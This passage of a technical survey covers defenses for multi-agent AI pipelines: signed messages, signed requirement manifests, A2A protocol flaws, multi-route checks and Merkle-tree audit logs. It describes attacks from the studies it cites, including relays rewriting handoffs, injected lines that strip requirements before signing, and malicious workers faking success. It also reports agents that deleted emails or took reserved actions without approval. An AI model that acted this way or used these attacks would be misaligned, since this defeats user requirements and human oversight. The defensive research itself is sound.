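| Nonce, a value used only once | The same order arrives twice |
| Issue and expiry times | Someone holds an order back and delivers it next month |

The last few fields guard against *replay*, in which an attacker delivers a genuine message again or somewhere else. A signed order to pay 1,800 is still valid the second time, so the payment worker's harness keeps a list of the nonces it has accepted and rejects any repeats. It can delete a nonce once the order has expired, which keeps the list short. The expiry time should allow for differences between clocks and for agents that take minutes over a task.

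A replay can look identical to a legitimate retry. If the connection drops before the orchestrator receives confirmation of a payment, its harness will resend the order with the same nonce. The payment worker's harness should then return the earlier result instead of paying again. It should also record the nonce before sending any money, because if it paid first and crashed before recording the nonce, it could accept the same order again.

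The harness does all of this, so the models need no access to the keys. It takes the order the orchestrator's model wrote, adds the nonce and times, and signs the result. A separate signing service or hardware module can hold the key and return signatures without releasing it. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used a test that searched every byte of every request to the models for the signing key. Hiding the key prevents leaks but not misuse. A misled orchestrator can still get a bad order signed unless the harness checks the order against fixed limits first.

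### A working example: provider-signed responses

Luo and colleagues built a defense of this kind, sign-c, for the relay problem. A gateway on the provider's side signs each response, and a small program on the user's machine, the shim, checks the signature before the agent acts. What the gateway signs is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn within it, q the request, c the fields the agent will execute, and H a hash function. The function κ converts its input to canonical form. For a response, it keeps only the ordered tool calls (identifier, name and arguments) and the reason the model stopped. The shim recomputes b from what it sent and received, and rejects the response unless everything matches.

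The session and turn numbers stop the relay from reusing an old response, and the digest of the request stops it from attaching a genuine response to a different question. Because b contains no clock time, this protection depends on never reusing a session identifier.

Luo and colleagues deliberately signed only part of the response. Relays often reorder fields or change spacing, so signing the raw bytes made the check reject legitimate traffic. But the partial signature leaves all prose unprotected, which is acceptable for a coding agent that acts only on tool calls and much less so for an orchestrator that acts on a written report from its invoice reader. To protect such handoffs, the signature would also have to cover the report, and the relay would have to leave its wording unchanged.

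A relay could also delete the signature, which would work if the shim accepted unsigned responses. The shim therefore needs advance information about whether the provider signs its responses and which key it uses. It can get this information directly from the provider's website, or the information can be included with the shim. Neither method offers much protection if the relay's operator also supplies the shim.

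The shim rejected all 411 tampered coding responses in the tests, as it should if the cryptography works. It also made no false rejections in 694 responses from a benchmark of general office tasks, which is more informative. But the relay in those tests only reordered fields and changed spacing. Relays that reassemble streamed text or translate between providers' formats may cause false rejections. The defense added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model took to answer. Luo and colleagues ran the signing gateway themselves, but in real use the model provider would have to sign the responses.

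### What the Agent2Agent protocol signs

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different organizations find each other and delegate tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project in August 2026, says version 1.0 was finalized on March 12, 2026. That version still seems to be current, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list 1.0.0 for a release dated November 2.

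The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encrypted connections in production and tells servers to authenticate every request, with mutual TLS as one of several options. A2A handles identity in the connection and leaves it out of its own messages. Its only standard signature is an optional one on the *agent card*, the document that lists an agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. As Chen and colleagues point out, the protocol has no integrity fields for messages or artifacts. A developer could add a signature through A2A's extension mechanism, but an agent that doesn't support the extension should ignore it and carry on unless its card marks the extension as required.

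Signing the card prevents one known attack, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide (Ghumare, 2026), describes how the publisher signs the card in canonical JSON and the client checks the signature. The signature header can also include the public key's location, which is convenient but risky, because an attacker can sign a false card and point to their own key. Ghumare therefore advises verifying the signature first and then deciding separately whether to trust the organization behind the key.

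Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, looked for flaws that remain even when everyone follows the specification and turns on every optional safeguard. They used Claude models to turn the text of version 1.0.0 into 929 separate statements and then into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, and searched the map for missing protections. The models proposed 17 flaws, and human reviewers confirmed 11. Three of them show how little authentication settles by itself:

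- **Shared conversations have no owner.** A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier. Any authenticated client that knows another client's identifier can start a task in that context, receive an answer based on the other client's history, and leave false information behind for later tasks.
- **Identity disappears after one hop.** If agent A delegates to B and B to C, C knows only that B called. When C asks for extra credentials, the request travels back up the chain and appears to the user to come from A. A malicious B can keep the credentials if they pass through it.
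- **Nobody checks skills.** A signed card shows who published it, but the agent may be unable to do what it advertises, or may exist to collect the data that clients send it.

Lotfi and colleagues propose to tie each context to the client that created it, carry the original user's identity in a signed token, and have third parties vouch for skills. The A2A steering committee is working with them on the first two. They built formal models of the three flaws, and in each model the attack worked under the existing rules and failed once they added the missing protection. They did not attack running systems, where developers may already have added their own checks. A server that ties contexts to their creators is safe from the first flaw, even though the specification doesn't require this check. The search may also have missed flaws beyond the 11 it found. Its reported F1 score of 84.6%, which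 combines false alarms with misses, assumes that it missed none.

### Comparing copies sent by different routes

Signatures require every organization to issue, store and replace keys. MIRROR, the defense that Lun and colleagues tested against their rebuilt attack, avoids this by sending each message over several routes and trusting the majority. With five routes, the sender's harness sends the full message and its SHA-256 digest over three and only the digest over the other two. The receiver accepts the message if at least three routes deliver the same digest, then takes the text from any full copy that matches.

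A relay that changes the message can also replace its digest, but this helps an attacker only if they control at least three of the five routes. In the tests, attacks never succeeded with one or two compromised routes and always succeeded with three or more. The design predicts this result, so it mainly shows that the program had no bugs.

It is much harder to establish whether real routes fail independently. Five routes through one cloud provider are effectively one route. Lun and colleagues advise that no single provider, region or administrator should carry a majority of the routes. For example, five routes could be split two, two and one among three providers. But two providers may rent from the same third company without the customer knowing, and if all the sender's traffic leaves through one company gateway, that gateway can change every copy. The experiments could not test any of this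 because all their routes shared one backend.

MIRROR needs no extra model calls, whereas having a language model judge each message used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system, and in some tests the judge blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. However, MIRROR uses more bandwidth, because it sends three full copies and two 32-byte digests for every message, and it adds a delay that nobody measured. Lun and colleagues themselves recommend signatures wherever the keys already exist, since a signature exposes tampering even when a message travels by a single route. One firm runs the invoice system, so signatures should be easy to arrange there. MIRROR makes more sense between organizations that cannot agree on whose keys to trust.

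### Replacing a signature algorithm

The signature-based defenses in this section depend on signatures being impossible to forge without the private key. A mathematical weakness that allowed forgery would affect every system using the same signature algorithm, even those that guard their keys carefully.

Sign-c uses Ed25519, and the card in Ghumare's example uses ES256. An operator cannot know in advance whether either algorithm will prove weak, but can prepare by listing every place where the system relies on a public-key algorithm, including certificates, agent cards, message signatures and software updates, and making sure that each can switch algorithms without a redesign.

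During a changeover, the sender can sign each message with both the old and new algorithms. A2A cards already have room for several signatures. The receiver's rule matters more than the sender's, because if the receiver accepts either signature, an attacker only has to forge the weaker one. Requiring both keeps messages safe as long as one algorithm remains unbroken. The receiver also needs its own list of acceptable algorithms, as in Ghumare's code, because a forger would otherwise label a message with whichever algorithm is broken. Operators usually allow either signature because old receivers cannot read the new one, so they should set a date after which the old signature no longer counts.

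Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In tests by Luo and colleagues, making an Ed25519 signature took 57 microseconds. RSA-3072 was 56 times slower, but even that would add only about three milliseconds to a response that takes many seconds. Signature size could matter more. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US signature standard designed to resist quantum computers, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. The larger size hardly matters for a payment order, but it does for a log with millions of short entries.

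Keys that ship with software, like those in sign-c's shim, take longer to replace because every user has to install an update. The update's signature also must not depend on the broken algorithm. MIRROR has no message signatures to replace, but if its routes run over TLS, an attacker who can forge certificates could impersonate the gateways on most routes.

The firm would have to sign its existing records again with the new algorithm, or have a trusted timestamping service do so, before the old algorithm is broken. The signature in a TLS handshake only has to be secure while the two sides connect, but an auditor may need to verify a signed payment approval years later. Once signatures can be forged, anyone can produce a backdated approval, so an old signature alone no longer proves that an approval is genuine.

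## Signing task plans and user requirements

A signature can't restore a requirement that was lost before the harness signed the message. In August 2026 alone, five studies described requirements that disappeared or weakened as work was passed between agents or summarized, in systems that nobody was attacking.

### Requirements lost without an attacker

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested language models on a bank analyst's task of running identity and money-laundering checks on customers. The same model worked alone, as a three-stage pipeline, or as an orchestrator with workers. Of the facts that had to pass through two handoffs to reach the agent that decided the case, Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of 16 in the pipeline and 22 of 26 under an orchestrator. It lost none when working alone, because there were no handoffs. The more capable gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 in the pipeline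 and 1 of 18 under an orchestrator.

The missing facts made the bank too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. In one task, the missing fact was a company's hidden owner, whom the system then failed to screen. In another, a customer had the same name as a politician on a watch list but a different date of birth and nationality. The worker's report left out these differences, so the system escalated an innocent customer's case. Both models handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly, so these counts show where facts get lost rather than how often a working system would break its rules.

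Summaries seem to lose restrictions more easily than the facts they apply to. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, had models summarize conversations that contained both practical details and restrictions on their use, such as "for the scheduler only". When the summaries were limited to 25 words, nearly all the practical details survived, but the score for restrictions fell from about 0.80 to 0.57, where 1 means every restriction survived word for word.

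Compaction causes the same kind of loss within a single agent's context. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reviewed an inbox under the instruction not to act until told to. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the compacted text no longer contained the instruction. Across the wider tests, compactors kept 17% of such instructions on average, although GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting.

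A requirement can also stay in the text but stop having any effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that correctly notes that a document lacks security approval. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. Several rounds of compression weakened or removed such requirements in 97.2% of runs, and in 31.9% the final agent chose a forbidden action. The second figure depends on the setup, because the final agent was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and mere caveats as not binding.

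Adding layers of delegation gives a requirement more chances to get lost. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. One task was close to the invoice example: check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approves. Systems with one level of supervisors took a reserved action in 2.7% of tasks, and systems with three levels did so in 19.8%. A single agent did so in at most 1%. The deeper systems also had more agents and more handoffs, so the number of levels alone may not explain the difference.

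The most successful remedies in these studies kept the requirement separate from the summary:

- *Lost in Context Compaction* tested a program that extracts the user's instructions before compaction and adds them back afterwards, which preserved over 90% of them.
- Xu and colleagues checked every pending action against the user's original request. This reduced unauthorized actions for every model, at a cost of 1.6 percentage points in completed tasks.
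- *Facts Without Rules* tested a list of who may see each fact. With a correct list, none of 48 outputs leaked anything. With a deliberately corrupted list, 44 of 48 did.

Such a list has to be correct to begin with, and a signature can then expose any change to it on the way.

### From a request to a signed manifest

Chen and colleagues propose a *signed manifest*, a list of the user's requirements in a form that code can check, which the harness signs before any worker sees it. In their system, an orchestrator reads the request, two workers each propose part of the answer, and a merger combines the proposals into a final decision. It works like this:

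1. For each mandatory requirement, the orchestrator copies the user's exact words and writes a rule that expresses them.
2. The harness drops any item whose quote does not appear in the request, or whose rule is not valid.
3. The harness numbers the remaining items, adds the task's identifier and a nonce, converts everything to canonical form and signs it.
4. When the manifest arrives, the harness checks the signature. If the check fails, the system stops before it calls any worker.
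5. The workers and the merger do their work, and code tests the final decision against every rule.
6. If the decision breaks a rule, the merger gets a list of the broken requirements and one chance to correct it. If the second attempt also breaks a rule, the system refuses to act.

The manifest for the invoice request could have three items:

| Exact quote | Rule |
|---|---|
| "that match a purchase order" | Every payment has a matching order in the firm's records |
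| "to registered vendors only" | Every payee is on the vendor register |
| "at most 5,000 in total" | The sum of all payments is 5,000 or less |

Suppose an attacker controls a relay that carries the manifest, and changes 5,000 to 50,000 in both the quote and the rule. The altered item is well formed, and its quote and rule still match. But the signature covers the original text, so the check on receipt fails and no worker starts. The bookkeeper gets an error message instead of two payments totaling 4,200. Without the signature, the harness would have checked the payments against the attacker's limit.

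Suppose the manifest arrives intact, but the merger proposes to pay all three invoices. Code flags that the total of 6,100 exceeds the limit and that the third company is not on the register. The merger can correct both problems by removing that company's 1,900 invoice. If the manifest had contained only the limit, the merger could have removed the 1,800 invoice instead and paid the unregistered company.

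The real rule language can express less than this example needs. It can state that a setting equals a value, or that a setting or a sum is at most some number, and it can combine these statements using "not", "and", "or" and "if". Every setting is named in advance and takes a whole-number value. The invoice system would need rules that cover any number of payments and rules that look things up. The harness should also do the lookup itself, because a rule that relied on the ledger worker's report would accept a false match.

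### What happened in the tests

Chen and colleagues wrote 48 artificial requests about IT access, financial approvals and new vendors. Each request is for three settings and contains two mandatory requirements, some preferences and a withdrawn draft rule as a distraction. The preferences always conflict with one of the requirements, so a system that loses the requirement will tend to break it. An *unsafe decision* is one that the system carries out even though it breaks a requirement in the original request.

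They compared six forms of handoff under five conditions, for a total of 1,440 runs with Qwen3-8B. In the first condition, nobody interferes. In the second, a relay shortens the handoff to at most 120 words. The other three are attacks: a relay rewrites a requirement, a tool sends one worker a message that the user has revised a requirement, or a tool sends the merger a message that a requirement is only advisory. The table shows the percentage of unsafe decisions.

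| Handoff | No interference | Shortened | Rewritten in transit | False notice to worker | False notice to merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 75.0 | 60.4 |
| Structured (JSON) | 56.2 | 56.2 | 91.7 | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| Structured, with a model as checker | 18.8 | 16.7 | 52.1 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Unsigned manifest | 14.6 | 14.6 | 79.2 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Signed manifest | 14.6 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
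| Signed manifest with perfect extraction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Across the three attacks, unsafe decisions fell from an average of 69.4% with structured handoffs to 9.0% with signed manifests. Much of this improvement is unrelated to the attacks, because the rates were already 56.2% and 14.6% when nobody interfered. The false notices barely changed the results for structured handoffs, and one of them coincided with slightly fewer unsafe decisions. Under those notices, the manifest mainly caught the ordinary mistakes of a weak model.

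Signing makes a difference only in the column for rewriting in transit. There, the unsigned manifest led to unsafe decisions in 79.2% of runs, because the code enforced the attacker's rule. The signed manifest led to none, which the cryptography guarantees. But the signed system refused to act in 97.9% of these runs, and in the rest it had failed to produce a manifest. Signing therefore prevents someone who can alter messages from causing a wrong payment this way, but they can still stop every payment.

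Refusals also explain most of the benefit when there is no attacker. In runs without interference, the signed system made the correct decision 43.8% of the time, the same as with structured handoffs, and refused 39.6% of the time. The manifest therefore turned many wrong decisions into refusals but did not make the model better at the task. In a payment system, a refusal is usually better than a wrong decision, provided someone has time to deal with the refusals.

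Chen and colleagues compared code and a model as checkers on the same decisions. Of 61 first decisions that broke a requirement, the code caught 78.7% and the model 59.0%. The model also raised far more false alarms, though the test included only 28 correct decisions. They did not try a stronger model or a better prompt for the checker, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

The code missed the remaining 21.3% because the manifests were wrong. When the researchers supplied perfect manifests, no unsafe decisions occurred in any condition, and correct decisions without interference rose to 60.4%. The orchestrator's most common error was recording a preference as a mandatory requirement, which happened in 54 of 139 items. Dropping false quotes helped little because only 3 of the 149 items originally extracted had a quote that wasn't in the request. In most of the bad items, the quote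 was accurate but the orchestrator drew the wrong rule from it.

The runs used HMAC, with one shared key in the harness. Chen and colleagues later replaced the HMAC tags with Ed25519 signatures on all 832 stored manifests, and every check gave the same result.

### Results with other models

The manifest's advantage when there is no attacker disappears with models that make fewer mistakes. Chen and colleagues repeated the study on a smaller scale with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b on 36 tasks each, and with GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, on 12 tasks. All figures are percentages of runs.

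| Model | Handoff | Correct, no interference | Unsafe, no interference | Unsafe, rewritten in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured | 97.2 | 2.8 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Signed manifest | 63.9 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured | 91.7 | 8.3 | 100.0 |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed manifest | 77.8 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Structured | 100.0 | 0.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Signed manifest | 91.7 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

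The manifest made these models slightly less safe when nobody interfered, because the code enforced rules that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. It also made them less useful. With gpt-oss-20b, 8 of the 36 tasks produced no usable manifest. In three of those, the harness couldn't parse the model's output format, so better engineering would recover part of the loss.

The study leaves out signing the structured handoff itself, which looks like a better option for such models. The signature would expose rewriting just as reliably. Without interference, gpt-oss-20b would presumably still be correct in about 97% of runs, because nothing would have to be turned into rules.

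The harness could also sign the user's original request and send it with every handoff, much as Xu and colleagues checked actions against the original. But each worker would then see the whole request, including parts it does not need, and no code would check the final decision. For the invoice system, a sensible compromise would be to sign the bookkeeper's full request and have developers write the checks for the payment limit and the vendor register by hand. A firm that pays invoices every day needs those two checks every time, so there is little reason to have a model write them again for each request.

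Chen and colleagues didn't test any current leading models, so it isn't clear how far these results apply to them. Structured handoffs could also be less reliable with longer requests and deeper chains of delegation than they were with three settings and two requirements.

### An injection before the signature

The harness signs whatever manifest the orchestrator produces, so the best time to attack is before signing. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding one hostile line to the text the orchestrator reads as the request. Depending on the template, the line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it, or told the orchestrator to omit it.

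| Model | Unsafe with signed manifest, no injection | Unsafe with signed manifest, after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In each of these unsafe runs after an injection, the manifest was already wrong when the harness signed it, so the signature protected the attacker's version of the requirement until the final check. The exact-quote rule didn't help, because the harness compared quotes with text that included the hostile line. Qwen3-8B appears to be the most resistant of the three models, but it also refused to act in 41.7% of these runs, often because the code had caught another violation.

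The attack works only if the attacker's text gets into the request. A stranger's email can't get in if the bookkeeper types everything, but people often paste or forward material along with their instructions. The bookkeeper might well forward a vendor's email and add "please pay this one too", and the harness would then treat both people's words as one request. Signed payment mandates have the same weakness, since an attacker can influence the decision before anyone signs it.

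The tests assume an honest orchestrator. An attacker who controlled it would not need injection, because they could write any manifest they liked using genuine quotes.

### Checks before signing

Chen and colleagues responded with a set of checks that run after the orchestrator has written the manifest and before the harness signs it. They describe eight and tested six, as a program that either approves the manifest unchanged or refuses to sign. Its main checks are these:

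- **Source:** each quote appears in the request, and its rule uses only settings that the quote names.
- **Origin:** the quote comes from text that the user wrote, rather than from forwarded material.
- **Kind:** the quote contains a word of obligation, such as "must", "only" or "never".
- **Completeness:** every sentence in the request that contains such a word has a valid item in the manifest.
- **Conditions:** a rule with an exception or condition covers everything that the sentence mentions.

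When the researchers applied the program to the recorded runs, it blocked all 76 unsafe decisions that had followed an injection. A program that refused at random, at the same rate as this one refused ordinary requests, would have let about 57 of the 76 through, so frequent refusals alone do not explain the result.

The completeness check was essential to catching the attack. The hostile line had made the orchestrator drop or distort a requirement, but the user's original sentence was still in the request, and the check found that no valid item covered it. Separating the user's text from forwarded text did not change any result, which is surprising because the attack arrived as forwarded text.

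The program also turned down legitimate requests:

| Model | Ordinary requests refused | Change in correct decisions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | −8.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | −2.8 |
| gemma-4-12b | 22.2% | 0.0 |

The second column overstates the loss from refusing requests. Of the 22 requests refused with Qwen3-8B, only 4 would have gone well, while 11 would have failed anyway and 7 would have ended in an unsafe decision.

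The perfect score against injections is a best case. Chen and colleagues designed the program after seeing the injection results, and took its list of phrases that cancel an obligation, such as "withdrawn" and "advisory", partly from the attacks. The ordinary requests came from the same generator used in development. Nobody tried to get around the checks, although at least one way to do so is known. An attacker could have the orchestrator quote the user's sentence accurately but change a value in the rule to another permitted one. For example, the quoted sentence could require approval at level 2 while the rule accepts level 1.

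The bookkeeper's request shows how closely the checks are fitted to the test sentences. "At most 5,000 in total" contains none of the listed words of obligation, so if the orchestrator quoted only that phrase, the program would refuse to sign the limit as a requirement. The completeness check, by contrast, can be too lenient, because it works sentence by sentence and the bookkeeper put three requirements into one sentence. A manifest with a valid rule about registered vendors could count as covering the whole sentence, even if it omitted the limit.

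One of the two untested checks looks the most useful for payments. Before signing, the harness would show the user each requirement that authorizes something irreversible, next to the words it came from, and ask for confirmation. The bookkeeper could read three short lines in a few seconds and would probably notice if the limit had changed to 50,000 or was missing. The check is much less likely to work if the list has forty items, or if the bookkeeper is seeing the same three lines for the hundredth time.

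### Revising a signed plan

A signed plan cannot change, so if the ledger is offline or the bookkeeper decides to raise the limit, the system needs a new version with a new signature. Attackers can fake such a revision, as in the false notice to a worker in Chen and colleagues' tests. A worker should therefore accept a revision only as a newly signed version, never as a statement in a tool result or a message.

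The requirements and the steps of the plan change for different reasons, so it makes sense to sign them separately. For the invoice system, the rules for approving a new version could look like this:

| Change | Who approves it | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger check timed out and has to run again | The harness, by fixed rules | A failure code from a fixed list |
| A step needs a tool that the task did not include | The bookkeeper | The name of the tool and the step that needs it |
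| The limit rises from 5,000 to 6,000 | The bookkeeper | A message from the bookkeeper's own login |
| A company joins the vendor register | The harness | The register itself, not a worker's report |

*Kaer* provides a tested method for changing the steps. It relies on a trusted orchestrator rather than on signatures, but a harness could use the same rules to decide when to sign a new plan. A worker that fails can report the problem to the planner only by choosing from a fixed list of conditions, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found". The planner then has seven operations: it can rerun a step, change the step's instructions, tools, worker or the earlier results it receives, add a step, or remove one. It cannot apply these to completed steps. The orchestrator accepts the new plan only if every tool is within the task's permissions and every result goes to an agent that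 is allowed to receive it. Any tool outside those permissions needs the user's approval.

These rules limit what a revision can do, but they don't guarantee that the plan still makes sense. Suppose a compromised ledger worker reports that its input lacks a value it needs. One repair *Kaer* suggests for this failure is to remove the step, here the ledger check. The shorter plan would give nobody a new tool. It would fail only if the routing rules let the invoice reader's output go only to the ledger worker, or if a signed requirement about purchase orders still applied to the final payment.

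*Kaer*'s developers tested it on 14 tasks that require a change of plan, with one malicious worker pursuing various goals. The comparison systems were Magentic-One, which has no special defenses, and ControlValve, which fixes the permitted order of agents before work begins. These are the results with GPT-5.6-sol:

| System | Attacks blocked | Tasks completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 91.4% |
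| ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| *Kaer*, with failure reports in free text | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| *Kaer* | 92.3% | 64.3% |

The fixed list of failures blocked many more attacks than free text did, but it lowered the task completion rate by 10 percentage points. Some tasks depend on details that no fixed list can include. A worker may discover that the figures it needs are on a particular web page, for example, but can't tell the planner which one. Most of the attacks that still worked bypassed replanning. In some, the worker reported success and put hostile text in its results, and in others it reported success without doing the work. A worker could also claim to lack a tool so that its task would move to the agent the attacker preferred.

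Replacing a plan must also not restore money already spent under the old one. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking each replacement plan against the authority that remains after the completed steps. If the system has paid the 1,800 invoice before the plan changes, the new plan's budget is 3,200, not 5,000. Obligations from the old plan also stay in force, and cancelling a step does not count as completing it.

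When the user changes a requirement, the system has to work out which earlier approvals are still valid, because keeping them all is dangerous and asking for them all again is tedious. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records which approvals depend on which facts and instructions, and gives each entry a version number. A change cancels only the entries that depend on it. If the bookkeeper raises the limit, the system has to check the total again, but the match between the 1,800 invoice and its purchase order remains valid. Only authenticated responses from the user can change what the user has authorized, and these responses cannot override a business rule.

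Wang and colleagues compared this method with the two simpler ones in constructed cases where permissions or facts had changed. Each method could request up to four missing approvals or pieces of evidence. The selective method led to a safe and correct outcome in 91.7% of cases, compared with 25.0% for reusing old approvals and 25.0% for starting again from nothing, which ran out of requests. On 164 airline and retail tasks with three models, the selective method also reduced the number of runs with an unsafe change from 75 to 8. It depends on developers listing the dependencies correctly, and if they miss one, an outdated approval stays in force.

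Replay is a risk after a revision too. If the bookkeeper lowers the limit from 5,000 to 3,000, a hostile relay could deliver the old manifest, whose signature is still valid. *CONTINUITY* (2026) assumes an attacker who can present outdated policies and remove parts of a signed record. In its design, each component that handles a task issues a new version with a signed receipt for the step, and a fixed program accepts or rejects the whole chain before anything takes effect. For the invoice system, a simpler measure may be enough. Each version of the manifest would have a number. Just before sending money, the payment worker's harness would request the current number from the orchestrator's harness over an authenticated connection, and it would not pay if it got no answer.

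## Tamper-evident artifacts and evidence for workers' claims

A signed manifest protects the bookkeeper's requirements, but a payment also depends on what happens after the harness signs the manifest. The ledger worker may report a match that doesn't exist, or someone may edit the payment list after a manager has approved it. A *tamper-evident* record lets a reader detect a later change, though it cannot prevent one.

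### Chaining the records

If the harness hashes the payment list when the manager approves it and again just before paying, it can detect any edit in between. Separate digests don't reveal whether a whole record has disappeared or moved, though. A *hash chain* does, because it mixes each record's digest with the value before it:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(rᵢ))

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If anyone changes the third of eight records, c₃ through c₈ all change.

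Like a single digest, the chain helps only if somebody else keeps a copy of its last value, c₈. Otherwise an attacker could rewrite the log and recompute the whole chain, or delete the last two records unnoticed, since the first six form a valid chain by themselves.

To check a single record in a hash chain, an auditor who holds only the chain's last value needs the value just before that record and the digest of every record after it. For the first record in a log of a million, that is about a million hashes.

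### Eight records and one root

A *Merkle tree* makes the check much shorter. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the resulting values in pairs, and so on until one value, the *root*, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162* defines the version for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that exposes wrongly issued web certificates.

Suppose the invoice system's log has eight records: the request, the signed manifest, the invoice details, the register lookup, the purchase-order comparison, the finance manager's approval, and the two payments. Their hashes form this tree:

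```
                      root
                /              \
           h1234                h5678
          /     \              /     \
       h12       h34        h56       h78
      /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

An auditor has the root and a copy of record 6, the approval, and wants to know whether that record is in the log. The log's operator supplies three hashes, h5, h78 and h1234, and the auditor works upward:

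| Step | The auditor computes | Supplied hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h6 = H(0 ‖ record 6) | none |
| 2 | h56 = H(1 ‖ h5 ‖ h6) | h5 |
| 3 | h5678 = H(1 ‖ h56 ‖ h78) | h78 |
| 4 | root = H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678) | h1234 |

If the result equals the root the auditor already has, record 6 is in the log exactly as shown. If the copy has 2,400 where the log has 1,800, h6 will be different, and so will every hash above it. The leading 0 or 1 distinguishes records from pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

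The same method works for any number of records. For n records, let k be the largest power of two smaller than n. Then

root(r₁ … rₙ) = H(1 ‖ root(r₁ … rₖ) ‖ root(rₖ₊₁ … rₙ)).

A record's proof consists of its proof within its own group, followed by the root of the other group. Each step up the tree adds one hash, so a proof in a tree of n records needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, which is three for eight records and 20 for a million.

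A similar proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor noted the root, H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56), when the log had six records. The operator now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor combines the first two to get the old root, and all three to get the new one. If both are correct, nobody has changed the first six records. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof and show that it needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes.

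### Checkpoints and outside witnesses

All of this depends on the auditor having the right root, so at regular intervals the operator signs a *checkpoint*, a short text with the log's name, the number of records and the root. The example checkpoint in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for countersigning checkpoints, covers 20,852,163 records in three lines.

A dishonest operator can sign two different checkpoints. The payment worker's harness could receive a log in which record 6 is an approval, while the auditor receives one in which it is a refusal. Both logs would have eight records, genuine signatures and valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around their auditing this way, so readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

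An outside *witness* reduces the need for that trust. It stores the last checkpoint from a log and requires a consistency proof with the next one. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new checkpoint. Readers can require that signature before they accept any inclusion proof. A witness doesn't need to read the records, so a firm can use one without revealing its payments.

Witnesses expose a double history only if both readers rely on the same honest witness. If every reader requires signatures from q of n witnesses, any two readers share at least 2q − n witnesses. With five witnesses and three required signatures, they could share only one, which might be corrupt. With four required, they share at least three, and the operator would have to corrupt them all. The witnesses must also be independent of the operator. For the invoice system, an external accountant would be better than a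 second server in the same IT department.

### What a log leaves out

A log can't reveal an event that was never recorded. If a worker has its own copy of the bank password, it can make a payment that never reaches the log, and every proof about the other records will still be valid. The best protection is to give the bank credentials only to the component that writes the log, so that no payment can happen without a record. The firm can also compare the log with its bank statement, which comes from outside the system.

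An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not what the other records contain. If the manager approves a payment in record 6 and withdraws the approval in record 9, a worker can send record 6 with a valid proof and leave out record 9. A reader who gets the entire log would notice the withdrawal, but the main reason for using a Merkle tree is to send only the relevant records.

Operators can also rewrite recent records without detection until they publish a checkpoint that covers those records. If the ledger worker reports a false match, the log will preserve the false report unchanged.

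### Who should write the record

Software developers have a similar problem with programs they download. They want to know which source code went into a program and which system built it, but a compromised build would misreport both. In-toto, a framework for this kind of provenance, has the parties to a build sign statements about the steps they carried out. The *Build* track of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades such statements by how hard they are to falsify. The last column gives a rough equivalent for invoices.

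| Level | Requirement | What it addresses | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A record of how the software was built | Mistakes | The ledger worker's notes on what it looked up |
| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build | The harness's signed record of the lookup |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build | A lookup that the worker cannot interfere with while it runs |

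At its higher levels, SLSA requires the platform to generate the data in the record itself, with a few exceptions such as the names and digests of the finished files. The platform must also have a control that stops the *tenant*, whoever is using the platform to build something, from tampering with the record. SLSA sets no minimum strength for this control because the aim is to deter people who could face legal or financial consequences. Those consequences don't deter a worker agent that has just followed instructions in a stranger's email, so the control has to make tampering impossible for it.

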